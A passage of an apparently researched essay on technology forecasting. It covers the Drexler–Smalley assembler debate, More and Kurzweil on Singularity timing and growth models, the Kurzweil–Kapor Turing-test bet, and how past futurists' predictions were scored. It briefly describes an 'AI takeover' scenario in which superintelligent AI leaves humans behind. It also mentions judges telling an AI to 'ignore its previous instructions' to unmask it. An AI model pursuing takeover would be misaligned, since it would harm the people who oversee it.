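where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*ₛ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Take a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre as an illustration, and let *d* be 0.1 nanometres, which is about the precision that the book claims. At room temperature *P* is then about one in 30 billion. If the arm turns out to be half as stiff, *P* rises to about one in 180,000. A designer who isn't sure of the stiffness therefore has to leave a wide safety margin, by assuming a weaker arm than she expects and checking that it would still be accurate enough.

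Small error rates matter because a product has so many parts. If one placement in a million went wrong, a copy of the arm would contain four errors on average, and fewer than 2% of copies would have none. At one error in 30 billion placements, only about one copy in 7,500 would contain an error. But this calculation covers only whether the arm is in the right place, not whether the right chemical reaction will happen there.

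### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He thought a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the available space and would stick to the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men debated the question. Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers. They would bring whole molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, as they do when an enzyme works.

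Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but wrote that they work only in water and that biology can't make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked whether Drexler knew of an equally precise chemistry that works without water. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, instead of the solvents and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He claimed that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, the designer would choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

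Drexler was right that he had never proposed the fingers. Smalley's point about the list is harder to answer. Drexler needs only one set of workable reactions, but it has to be large enough to build the arm, its tips and the machinery that supplies it. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted governments to prepare for the technology, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the technology couldn't work. Even if that is right, Smalley's failure doesn't show that it can work.

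In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an expert committee accepted that the technical arguments use established science, but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies such systems would eventually reach. Safety margins don't remove this doubt, because they can allow for a stiffness that is lower than expected but not for a reaction that doesn't happen.

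Later experiments give some support to Drexler. Rintamaki describes a Japanese group that in 2003 used the fine probe of an atomic force microscope to lift single silicon atoms off a very cold surface and put them back. He counts five milestones on the way to Drexler's goal: any mechanically driven chemistry, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers, and an object large enough to see. The Japanese experiment belongs to the first, and in 2024 he knew of no motor built this way. He thinks the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower and weaker than the book suggests. Such a shortfall would matter more than it would for an ordinary design, because Drexler's method is meant to give figures that later engineers can at least match.

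Living cells are stronger evidence that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* criticizes Drexler's approach but accepts that fully functional machines on this scale are possible in principle, because cells contain them. But cells work in water with soft materials, so we can learn little from them about whether a stiff arm could work in a vacuum.

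### From possible to predicted

Even if Drexler's design is sound, we can't infer from that whether or when anyone will build it. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives an example from computing. Engineers knew the basic idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a programmable mechanical computer followed a few years later. But nobody built computers from relays until much later, because there was no good theory of computation. A forecaster in 1840 could have been right that such a machine was possible and still been wrong by a century about when it would arrive.

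Forecasters have disagreed about molecular manufacturing in the same way. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s it would provide tools to combat poverty, overcome disease and clean up the environment. Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* reports that another participant in the debate, David Berube, expected it to take at least 50 years. Both could accept every calculation in *Nanosystems*, because none of them gives a date. The National Research Council's committee did estimate that manufacturers might pattern chips at the scale of atoms in about forty years, but only by assuming that the smallest feature would keep halving every five years from 90 nanometres. Eight halvings give 0.35 nanometres. The committee warned that the actual course would depend on many unpredictable factors.

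An example with invented numbers shows how much a possibility argument can add to a forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the arm would work. If it would, there is a 40% chance that by 2060 somebody will find a way to make the tools for building it, and if they do, a 50% chance that somebody will pay for the work in time. The chance that the arm exists by 2060 is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%. Proof that the design works would raise this only to 20%. The 40% depends on future discoveries, so Popper's argument applies to it directly, and the 50% depends on what people choose to do.

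Those choices also make it hard to draw conclusions when a predicted invention doesn't appear. According to Rintamaki, nearly all the money in the American government's nanotechnology programme went to the kind of research that Smalley favoured. The absence of a working assembler is therefore only weak evidence that Drexler's design is wrong.

Drexler has also claimed that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law" (Edge, *Drexler's Law*). This fits Deutsch's view that only a lack of knowledge can prevent us from doing what physics permits. But neither man gives a deadline, so no delay could show that he was wrong. Kurzweil's prediction for the 2020s is easier to test.

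## What did Max More and Ray Kurzweil disagree about?

Kurzweil could name a decade for molecular manufacturing because he thinks that information technologies improve exponentially, at a rate that itself rises, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Max More wanted much the same future but didn't believe that an exponential trend could predict when it would arrive. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), they compared their expectations and found that their best guesses about timing were only about five years apart. They still disagreed about how much confidence the trend justifies, and about whether people and institutions would slow the change.

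### A surge instead of a jump

More first set out his view in his 1998 reply to Vinge. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build AI of human ability, but he questioned Vinge's expectation that superintelligence would follow almost at once and then transform the world within days or weeks. More pointed out that the world is already full of minds with human intelligence, and that the scientists who study intelligence have not worked out how to raise their own. He argued that a faster mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and help from people and companies that work at their own pace.

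More gave no formula for this, but computer designers have one, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes up half of a research project and laboratory work the other half, a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would still need just over half the usual time to finish it. Even if thinking took up 90% of the project, the work would go only ten times faster. More concluded that we should expect "a Surge, not a Singularity", by which he meant fast but continuous change.

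By 2002 he had begun to call the surge a kind of Singularity, and he distinguished it from two others:

- The wall is the prediction horizon, which some people put at a fixed date around 2035.
- The AI takeover, which More associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, begins when superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves humans behind. In happier versions the AIs raise humans to their own level by uploading them.
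- The surge is a historically brief passage from the human to the posthuman condition. People could be at different stages of it at the same time, and More thought it fairly likely that they would stop ageing before they became superintelligent.

More expected the surge but didn't think it inevitable, since people might destroy themselves first or turn against change. He also kept the idea of a prediction horizon. He thought that as progress accelerates, we can predict fewer years ahead, but the horizon still moves to later dates. For example, if people could predict thirty years ahead in 2000 and fifteen in 2020, their horizon moved from 2030 to 2035.

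He also expected posthuman life to be "largely if not completely incomprehensible" to present humans. His forecast therefore has less content than its reasonable tone suggests, because it describes the speed and shape of the transition but very little of the world after it.

### A range and two dates

Max More said he was more confident about general trends than about specific dates. He expected the posthuman Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He accepted that hardware would probably match the brain by about 2030, but was not yet convinced that superhuman intelligence would immediately follow.

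Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the Singularity would come in about 2045. He left sixteen years between them because he thought biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields would need that time to mature. He also claimed that one can describe each stage as the likely result of the previous stage. He expected that scientists would work out how the brain works by 2029, engineers would use the results to build human-level AI, people would merge ever more closely with machines, and nonbiological intelligence would then vastly exceed unenhanced human intelligence.

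Kurzweil answered the worry that future changes will be incomprehensible by saying that every change will make sense to someone at the time, though that someone may be a superintelligence. This is little help to a forecaster in 2002, who would need to understand the changes of 2045 before they happen.

Both men could reasonably claim success if the Singularity came in 2048, but only Kurzweil would be wrong if it came in 2075. More's range was therefore safer but harder to learn from. It could still guide a decision, such as how much to save, which More himself mentioned. Someone sure that the curve will turn almost vertical in 25 years might sensibly spend nearly everything before then, but a 40-year-old who accepts More's range should keep paying into a pension.

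Max More also disliked dating the Singularity because he feared a date would attract the kind of belief that some Christians have in the rapture. He knew advocates of long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they hoped medicine would cure ageing before they died. This is a fair warning about how people use a forecast, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

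### How a surge turns into a wall

Kurzweil's mathematics begins with two quantities. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Leaving out the constants, *V* = *W* and d*W*/d*t* = *V*, so

d*W*/d*t* = *W*, which gives *W* = *W*₀e^*t*

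This is ordinary exponential growth. Knowledge doubles every 0.69 units of time for ever and is never infinite.

But Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time itself getting shorter, from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2002. To explain this he added spending on computers, *N*, which grows exponentially on a schedule of its own. Knowledge then grows as d*W*/d*t* = *N* × *W*. With *N* = e^(*at*), the solution is

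*W* = *W*₀ exp((e^(*at*) − 1)/*a*)

which is a double exponential, because the growth rate also grows exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil prints at this step simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which rises more slowly, but the curve he fits to his data is a true double exponential.) Even so, *W* is finite on every date. This is the surge in mathematical form, and Kurzweil called it the conservative view.

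Moravec had told Kurzweil in 1999 that *V* = *W* was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the number of components on a chip, together they quadruple the result. Ten such inventions would multiply it about a thousandfold. This reasoning gives *V* = e^*W*, which implies that knowledge becomes infinite within a finite time. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that this overstated the growth, since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

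Kurzweil then got the same result from the milder assumption that spending grows in proportion to knowledge rather than on its own schedule. Total computing power is then *W* × *W*, and d*W*/d*t* = *W*². If *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is infinite at *t* = 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the argument about programs that design their own computers. Kurzweil's own version includes a constant that lets knowledge start from zero, and its solution is *W* = tan *t*, which is infinite at *t* = π/2.

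The table shows several versions of the feedback, with *W* starting at 1 each time.

| Computing power | Knowledge at time *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *V* = √*W* | (1 + *t*/2)² | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| *V* = *W* | e^*t* | Doublings at equal intervals |
| *V* = *W*^1.1 | 1/(1 − *t*/10)^10 | Infinite at *t* = 10 |
| *V* = *W*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | Infinite at *t* = 1 |
| *V* = e^*W* | −ln(0.37 − *t*) | Infinite at *t* = 0.37 |

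Moravec noticed that the infinity appears somewhere between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*², and found the cases in between hard to analyse. For simple powers of *W*, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if the exponent is above 1, but never if it is exactly 1. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1, or even to 1.001, therefore turns a surge into a wall, although the wall is much further off than with *V* = *W*². The cases are hard to tell apart from early data. At *t* = 0.1, knowledge has reached 1.105 if *V* = *W* and 1.111 if *V* = *W*², but by *t* = 0.9 the figures are 2.5 and 10.

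Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Kurzweil assumed that the formulas stop just short of that. But then some factor missing from the equation must take over before *t* = 1, and we can't use the equation to work out when. For example, if knowledge has some upper limit *K*, multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − *W*/*K*) makes *W* level off at *K*, however strong the feedback was. More raised this kind of objection, but he admitted that he had no way of formally modelling the factors that might slow progress down, and he gave this as his reason for not offering specific forecasts. Economists now try to estimate similar exponents for AI research, which would at least show which row of the table we are in.

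### Kurzweil's curve and real computers

Kurzweil's dates come from a formula that he fitted to the computers of the twentieth century. For a year *y*, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. For 2023, the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11 = 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For 2026, the formula gives about 10¹⁷.

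He compared these figures with the brain's computing capacity. If the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection performs 200 calculations per second, the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that number in late 2023. By 2037, one cent should buy the computing capacity of one brain, and by 2049, $1,000 should buy that of ten billion brains.

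Actual hardware is well behind Kurzweil's curve. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia launched a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, the standard format for graphics and much scientific work. That is roughly 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, while Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, nearly a thousand times more. By this measure, the card is about nine years behind. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for AI work, but those operations use 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, and the total includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even if we accept this count, the card falls short by a factor of about thirty, which puts it between four and five years behind. Including the price of the rest of the computer would widen both gaps.

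It is unclear which count is fairer. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain counts each event at a connection between neurons as one calculation, and nobody has shown which chip operations that corresponds to. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers might be enough to reproduce the event, or a faithful simulation might need thousands of steps.

This would not much trouble Kurzweil, who argued that even if his estimate for the brain were wrong by orders of magnitude, the date would shift by relatively few years. On his curve, a tenfold increase takes only about three years in the 2020s. But the delay depends on how fast computing power grows. The brain figure is about 380 times what the card offers for $1,000 in 32-bit operations, a gap of between eight and nine doublings. If computing power doubles every eleven months, as the formula implies, $1,000 will buy a brain's worth by about 2033, but if it doubles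 every two years, that won't happen until about 2042.

Kurzweil's description of the trend seems to have changed too. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said that computing power had followed "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" for 81 years. A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time. His 2002 formula produces a line that curves upwards, and without that curve the law of accelerating returns describes only steady exponential growth.

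### Curves that level off and problems that get harder

The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that what looks like an exponential is only the early part of one. The two can look almost identical for a long time. If an exponential and an S-curve both start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, and the S-curve levels off at 1,000, then the S-curve is at 9.9 when the exponential reaches 10, and at 91 when the exponential reaches 100. They would be hard to tell apart from the data up to that point, but by the time the exponential reaches 1,000, the S-curve is only at about 500.

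Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he replies that a new one then takes over, as transistors took over from relays and integrated circuits from separate transistors, so the overall trend continues. This has happened several times, which is evidence for his view, but he describes the past replacements without explaining why the next one must arrive on time.

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different problem in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that engineers need not only faster hardware but also software as capable as a mind, and that to write it they would first have to understand the brain. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, which Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. In the equations above, this means that each addition to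 knowledge takes more work as *W* grows. Dividing *W*² by *W* to allow for this gives ordinary exponential growth, and dividing by *W*^1.5 gives growth slower than any exponential.

Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be so complicated, because the genome contains limited information about it. In the 2002 dialogue he had estimated that the genome compresses to 23 million bytes, about half of which specify the brain's initial state. The genome's size limits how long the instructions are, but what they produce can still be hard to understand. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet people have studied the game for centuries.

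More had made a simpler version of the software objection, that programming languages and tools seemed to improve slowly. Kurzweil cited speech recognition in reply. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training, while in 2002, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. But he also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, compared with every year for hardware. At those rates, programmers would become about 23 times more productive from 2002 to 2029, while hardware performance per dollar would increase more than 100 million times. If slow parts hold back fast ones, as More claimed, Kurzweil's own estimate is a reason to expect delay.

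The systems that have since come closest to Kurzweil's 2029 milestone are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. Neither side had made this approach central to its argument. Kurzweil planned to reverse-engineer the brain, though he said this wasn't the only way. So Allen and Greaves may have been right that understanding the brain is slow work, but wrong to think that AI had to wait for it.

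### Have people and institutions slowed AI down?

The obstacles to rapid change that More emphasised were mostly human. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when they finally reorganised their work around the machines. In his job helping companies deal with change, he had often seen customer-management software projects fail even though the software worked, because nobody had changed the staff's procedures or incentives. He suspected that Kurzweil's curve might describe the invention of new technologies very well but not their full use and effects.

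Kurzweil accepted that many organisations can't adapt, but thought others would replace them. He compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He said people who still plough with oxen haven't slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. He also argued that new technologies spread faster than old ones did, so the lag was shrinking.

The oxen example works because Intel needs nothing from those farmers. It wouldn't work for a slow supplier, regulator or customer that Intel depended on, and More's cases were of that kind.

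Figures from 2026 offer some support to both Kurzweil and More. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a month, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. Kurzweil could cite this as rapid adoption, since electricity and the telephone took decades to spread. More could reply that a yes-or-no question counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around it.

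Software development is a better test because AI tools are strong there and programmers have adopted them eagerly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gain shrank at each step from writing code to finishing a product to having people use it, much as More would have predicted.

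Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what this might mean. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times faster, everything else about making software stayed the same, and output rose by a factor of 1.3. Coding must then have been about 36% of the work, so even instant coding would raise output by only 56%. This is too pessimistic as a long-range forecast, because AI may also take over testing, design and the other steps, and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. But the calculation shows why a forecaster can't infer AI's effect on the economy directly from what the tools can do.

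The lag doesn't yet settle the disagreement. Max More thought Kurzweil's models might overstate progress in the early stages and understate it in the last ones, when people could alter their own minds and habits and practice would catch up with technology. He therefore expected events to converge on Kurzweil's curve in the end. A delay in 2026 fits his prediction, but if releases and downloads caught up within two or three years without any such change in people, that would count against him.

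### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Around the time of the dialogue, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor thought no machine would understand human experience well enough to pass. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses.

In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out demanding rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, making 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. If a machine does both before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

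Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then said which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, participants chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

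This is strong evidence that the model can pass for human in a short chat with a stranger, but much weaker evidence about who will win the bet. A typical game had eight messages, and in most games the participants made small talk. Participants were most likely to pick out the human when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did either. A judge with two hours could try many such tricks and check whether the answers stayed consistent.

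Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014, when people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, he published a transcript to show how poor it was and predicted a long period of dubious claims. The claims have continued, and in June 2026 *The Week* ran a report by Rao (2026) under the headline *AI has passed the Turing test*.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet that an AI will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether this would happen, and in October 2025 they put the probability at 85%. On the same site, the median date for an AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test was May 2029. That implies a probability only a little above one-half by the end of 2029, so the forecasters either thought the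 bet's test was easier or had not compared the two questions.

Winning the bet would support Kurzweil's date for one milestone, but it would not show how his many other dated predictions have turned out. It would lend less support to his prediction of the Singularity in 2045. He said in 2002 that passing the test would not itself be the Singularity, and if a language model passes, it will have done so without the complete account of the brain from which he derived the date.

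### What each man would need to show

Kurzweil told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the test before 2029 but that he saw no reason to change his prediction, and he also kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the remark that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke is about forecasts that always stay the same distance ahead. Kurzweil's forecast may have other faults, but its date has stayed fixed, so the Singularity has gone from 43 years away in 2002 to 19 years away now.

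Kurzweil still describes the stages in between, most recently in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article, he expects people's online traces to allow convincing digital copies of individuals by the end of this decade. In the same account, he expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and to have multiplied human intelligence a million times by 2045. The robots are the weakest part of this forecast because they depend on the kind of molecular machinery that Drexler and Smalley argued about, and we can't predict from a curve for the price of computing when anyone will be able to build it.

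More later wrote the Proactionary Principle, which covers how people should make forecasts. He proposed it in the mid-2000s as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which people hold back a new technology until it is shown to be safe. More wanted people to protect the freedom to innovate and to weigh the drawbacks of restricting a technology as carefully as its risks. This requires forecasts, and he asked forecasters to use an explicit, structured procedure, publish it, choose disinterested experts, appoint someone to argue the opposite case, and let a panel review the result.

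More's own estimate of the brakes falls short of that standard. In 2002 he said they might delay the transition by a couple of years or perhaps by twenty, and gave no probabilities. Adding that delay to Kurzweil's date gives a range of 2047 to 2065. A forecaster could narrow the range by listing the brakes, looking up how long each one delayed electricity, computers and the Web, and asking people who study such delays how much shorter they expect each one to be for AI.

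## How accurate were past futurists' dated predictions?

Nobody can score Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 yet, but he has published dated predictions for decades, and many of those dates have passed. By his own count, 127 out of 147 came true, or 86%. Twelve of the 127 were only "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Independent scorers have given him much lower marks, and they disagree so widely that a reader has to know how each one scored the predictions.

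### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes 2009 and 2019 in the present tense. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) took 172 statements about 2009 from the book and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say they couldn't decide. Of the ratings from nine volunteers he recruited himself, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site that awarded points for helping, were harsher, at 30% and 57%. Few people rated every statement, so the gap may partly reflect which statements they picked, as well as how strictly they read them.

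Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and in 2020 he collected ratings from 34 people, 24 of whom rated the whole list. Just over half of the 3,078 ratings were "false", about 15% were "weakly false", 12% were "weakly true" and 12% were "true". Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones.

One of Kurzweil's clearest hits was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would still be a political issue, with "practically every move" a person made "stored in a database somewhere". Armstrong thought this would have been far from obvious in 1999. Kurzweil's worst misses were about virtual reality. He wrote of 2019 that the "all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing", and everyone who rated that statement called it false. The assessors agreed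 completely on only four other statements, all of which they judged false and all of which were about meeting or touching people through the same technology.

Dan Luu, an engineer who has worked at Google, rated 59 of Kurzweil's predictions and found only 4 correct, or 7%. They came from the Wikipedia list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86%, and Luu required each one to be true as written and on time. He allows that a more generous selection would give 7 out of 62, or 11%. Kurzweil had said, for example, that by the early 2000s people would use translating telephones to speak to each other in different languages. Luu marked this wrong because such translation was hopeless even in 2010. The list omits one of Kurzweil's best predictions, made in 1990, that a computer would beat the top human chess player by 2000, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. It also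 omits one of his worst, that life expectancy would be over a hundred by 2019.

Luu found another prediction whose date kept moving. In 2001 Kurzweil said that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that people's remaining years would stop shrinking. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029. He had therefore postponed this prediction by 18 years over a 15-year period, though he has kept his dates for the Turing test and the Singularity.

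### How one record gets several scores

A futurist's accuracy score depends partly on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though they suspected the second was only trivially true, so Kurzweil got one out of two. A scorer who treated the whole sentence as one prediction would probably mark it false.

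Many of the statements also stand or fall together. If virtual reality disappoints, so does every claim about what people will do in it. When any two statements in a list of *n* have a correlation of *r* on average, the list tells us about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent predictions would. For 105 statements and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 25% could easily get none of nine right, or four, by luck alone. Nobody has measured the correlation among Kurzweil's statements, so the 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows why a long list can be weaker evidence than it looks.

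The share of the book's statements for 2019 that count as true ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on how the assessors' ratings are combined. Armstrong's 12% is the share of all ratings that were "true", not the share of statements. Luu averaged each statement's ratings on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and found that only 3 of the 105 statements came out nearer to true than to weakly true. A later reanalysis, which excluded nine assessors who had left large gaps, also got 3 this way. But the median rating was "true" for 6 statements, and the most common rating was "true" for 14.

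For example, assessors most often rated a statement about cochlear implants, which let some deaf people hear, as "true". Its average rating was still about 2.5, because many assessors chose 4 or 5. The assessors probably interpreted Kurzweil's phrases "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

A forecaster can also raise their score by making safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. This is a good way to expose bad forecasts, but someone who uses it won't foresee a big change until it is already very likely. Kurzweil's correct predictions in Luu's sample were also mostly dull, such as the prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. They are weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns, since people who had never heard of it would have made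 the same predictions.

Armstrong wrote that even 30% true was much better than chance, and a reader asked him what the chance rate was. Nobody knows, because these predictions aren't coin tosses. A natural comparison is with the share *b* that an informed person of the time would have got right with predictions of similar boldness. If the forecaster's own share is *h*, one measure of skill is

(*h* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

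which is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for someone no better than the comparison. Kurzweil's 42% for 2009 gives 0.28 if *b* is 20%, but −0.16 if *b* is 50%. It is too late to collect *b* properly for a book from 1999. One of Armstrong's readers had gone through it as a high school student when it came out, marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with, and he offered to look for his copy.

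### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Kurzweil rarely gave probabilities, but the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came close in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate these forecasts on a five-point scale, from best to worst: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the hundred averaged "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

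The four best predictions were inexpensive high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and many uses for lasers. The experts gave their lowest marks to two predictions of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Nuclear explosives for mining and an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles scored almost as low. The experts disagreed most over loosely worded predictions, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

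Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Their statement that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their first list is ambiguous. But they also described a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have put everything on the first list above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

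Their overconfidence gives them a poor Brier score, where lower is better. If they gave each of the hundred forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%, but even then they score 0.29. With the same forecasts, they would have scored slightly better than 0.25 if they had given each one a 45% chance.

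Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser thinks they meant this to apply to the book's broad scenarios, and a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but predictions. He is more concerned that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items. Without their answers for comparison, we can't tell whether 45% was a good or poor result.

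### Three novelists and a language model

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to study a set of predictions that nobody had selected for accuracy. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are known mainly for their fiction, and commissioned the research group Arb to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that work. It marked each prediction as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested.

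Karnofsky looked at predictions that reached at least thirty years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive hits, and Heinlein got about 35%. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) sums up Arb's results by calling the writers neither great nor terrible.

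The work took about eight person-weeks, which helps explain why so few futurists' records have been examined. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could do it with less labor. He gave two OpenAI models an article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions on different runs, while the reasoning model o1 was more consistent and found 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did.

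This is a promising start, but with only ten cases, the observed agreement of 7 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which explains part of the agreement. Newer models can probably follow such instructions better, but they would still have to decide what counts as a prediction, and people dispute Arb's own scores on that point.

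### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's "poor"

Karnofsky argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are so bad at predicting the distant future that such arguments deserve little attention. He answered that three novelists, including Asimov, had done "fine" even though they guessed casually and gave no probabilities, and he rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He thought researchers who spend thousands of hours weighing evidence about AI should do better than the novelists, and that we should take them seriously even if they only matched Asimov.

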